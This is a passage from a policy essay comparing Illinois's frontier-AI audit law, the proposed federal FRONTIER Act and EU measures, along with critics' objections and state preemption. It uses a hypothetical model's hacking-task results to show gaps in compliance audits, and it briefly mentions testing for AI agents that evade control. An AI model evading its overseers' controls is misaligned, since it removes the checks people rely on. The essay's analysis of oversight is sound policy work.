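A hypothetical developer promises in its framework to give each new model 100 hacking tasks before release, with half an hour for each, and to add stronger safeguards if the model solves more than 50. Its newest model solves 38. Staff record the result, a senior manager signs the form, and the model goes on sale without the stronger safeguards. A compliance auditor checks the records, interviews the manager and correctly concludes that the company kept its promise.

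A safety evaluator then gives the model the same tasks with better tools and a full day for each, as a serious attacker might, and the model solves 81 of them. The company has passed its compliance audit but is selling a model that is dangerous by the company's own measure.

Illinois requires the first kind of audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". The law lists the subjects a framework must address, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, but doesn't specify where those thresholds should be. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, because a company that promises stronger safeguards above 30 solved tasks is more likely to break its promise, and pay a fine, than one that sets the limit at 80.

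The compliance audit is still useful. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York also require developers to publish frameworks, but neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow them. An Illinois auditor should discover if a company skipped the hacking tests in its framework. Publication also lets critics identify weak frameworks, although Akerman describes this as a "buyer beware" approach that leaves judgement to the public.

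The FRONTIER Act would narrow the gap. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and licensed organisations would assess whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough.

The bill oddly treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an assessor valued the benefits at $20 billion and the expected catastrophic losses at $15 billion, the model would pass. Most safety rules involve a similar trade-off, but two competent assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten about either number. The people who benefit may also not be the people who bear the risk.

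The EU's appendix is closest to the safety evaluator's test because outsiders examine the model itself. They might find that it solves 81 tasks without learning whether the company protects the weights from theft or follows its own release rules. A thorough audit would combine these checks, as AAL-2 does.

### Objections and replies

California and dozens of national governments are interested in mandatory audits, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

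The technology trade association NetChoice told legislators in May, in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for frontier safety audits. It said companies would have to "hire non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk a fine. It asked the state to drop the audit requirement, or at least to study first whether auditors could do the work.

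NetChoice's objection about standards has merit, because the law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and frontier safety has none of its own. But a few organisations already assess frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 feasible now. Checking whether a company did what it promised is also ordinary auditing work, and developers have until 2028 to comply.

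The federal bill handles the shortage of auditors better for its harder check, the adequacy assessment, which would not become compulsory until at least a year after the government licenses an organisation with capacity to take on a client. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such organisations are feasible (DLA Piper, 2026), which is close to NetChoice's alternative.

NetChoice also warned that the costs would fall hardest on startups. This objection is less convincing because the Illinois law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Even a $600,000 audit would cost a company just above that threshold about 0.12 per cent of its annual revenue.

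Other critics worry that auditors will depend on the companies they audit. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose, and proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. Avani Desai sees a "giant loophole" in a White House AI deal that involves independent assessments. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she reasonably asks who audits the auditors, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance.

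Illinois bans financial ties between developers and their auditors, and bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. A developer therefore can't pay a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, which was the problem in Gujarat.

The FRONTIER Act would provide stronger protections. The assessor would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it. The government could also order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much like Gujarat's re-checks, and revoke the licence of an assessor that had approved a model with inadequate safeguards. However, the developer would still choose its assessor.

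The bill would also protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might risk assessing a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But complete immunity for carelessness goes too far, and a cap on damages would still give assessors a financial reason to be careful.

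Audits could also create false confidence. In its September overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. In a companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT adds that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point about the access developers have promised outsiders.

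Brundage and colleagues propose printing the assurance level on every report, along with the assumptions behind its conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to describe any material limits on their access. Both measures would help careful readers, but a company might advertise only that it had passed an independent audit.

### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risks. This would block the Illinois audit requirement, possibly before anyone had completed an audit under it. The sponsors want to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

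MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and enforcement in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical. It reports that OpenAI has endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". Illinois would let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, so Congress could prevent duplicate audits there without overriding the state. The next state to legislate may still write something quite different.

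An earlier and broader draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act sets no end date for its restriction on states, so a weak federal system could block better state ones indefinitely.

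Illinois's law may change even if Congress does nothing. Miller (2026) reported the day after the signing that technology lobbyists planned to seek adjustments to the law before it takes effect.

### What a buyer would learn

Suppose the imaginary housing office's vendor builds its rent-assistance tool on a model from a large frontier developer. Under either American text, the office could download the audit report free of charge from the developer's website. The developer could redact parts of the report to protect trade secrets or security, but would have to explain the redactions.

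The report might not be current. If a developer published an Illinois audit in July 2028 and released a new model in August, the next report might not appear until the following summer. The law also sets no deadline for finishing an audit once the developer has hired the auditor.

The FRONTIER Act's assessments would be more current because they would take place every six months. An assessor that found an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. But the bill's publication rule covers only the regular reports. The office could therefore rely on a withdrawn conclusion for months without knowing. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to post a notice of the withdrawal on the same page as the original report.

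The office would learn little about its tool from even a current report, because these audits, like METR's evaluations, concern catastrophic risks. The vendor probably isn't a frontier developer, so it wouldn't need its own audit. The report would be more useful to a state agency that runs AI agents on its networks, because the agency would want to know whether the developer tests for agents that evade control.

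Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep their own rules for state government purchases, so Illinois could still demand an AAL-2 audit from any developer whose model it uses. The exception doesn't mention purchases by cities, so it is less clear whether a city housing office could do the same. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of their purchases, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. They also suggest requiring frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers their own reason to read the audits.
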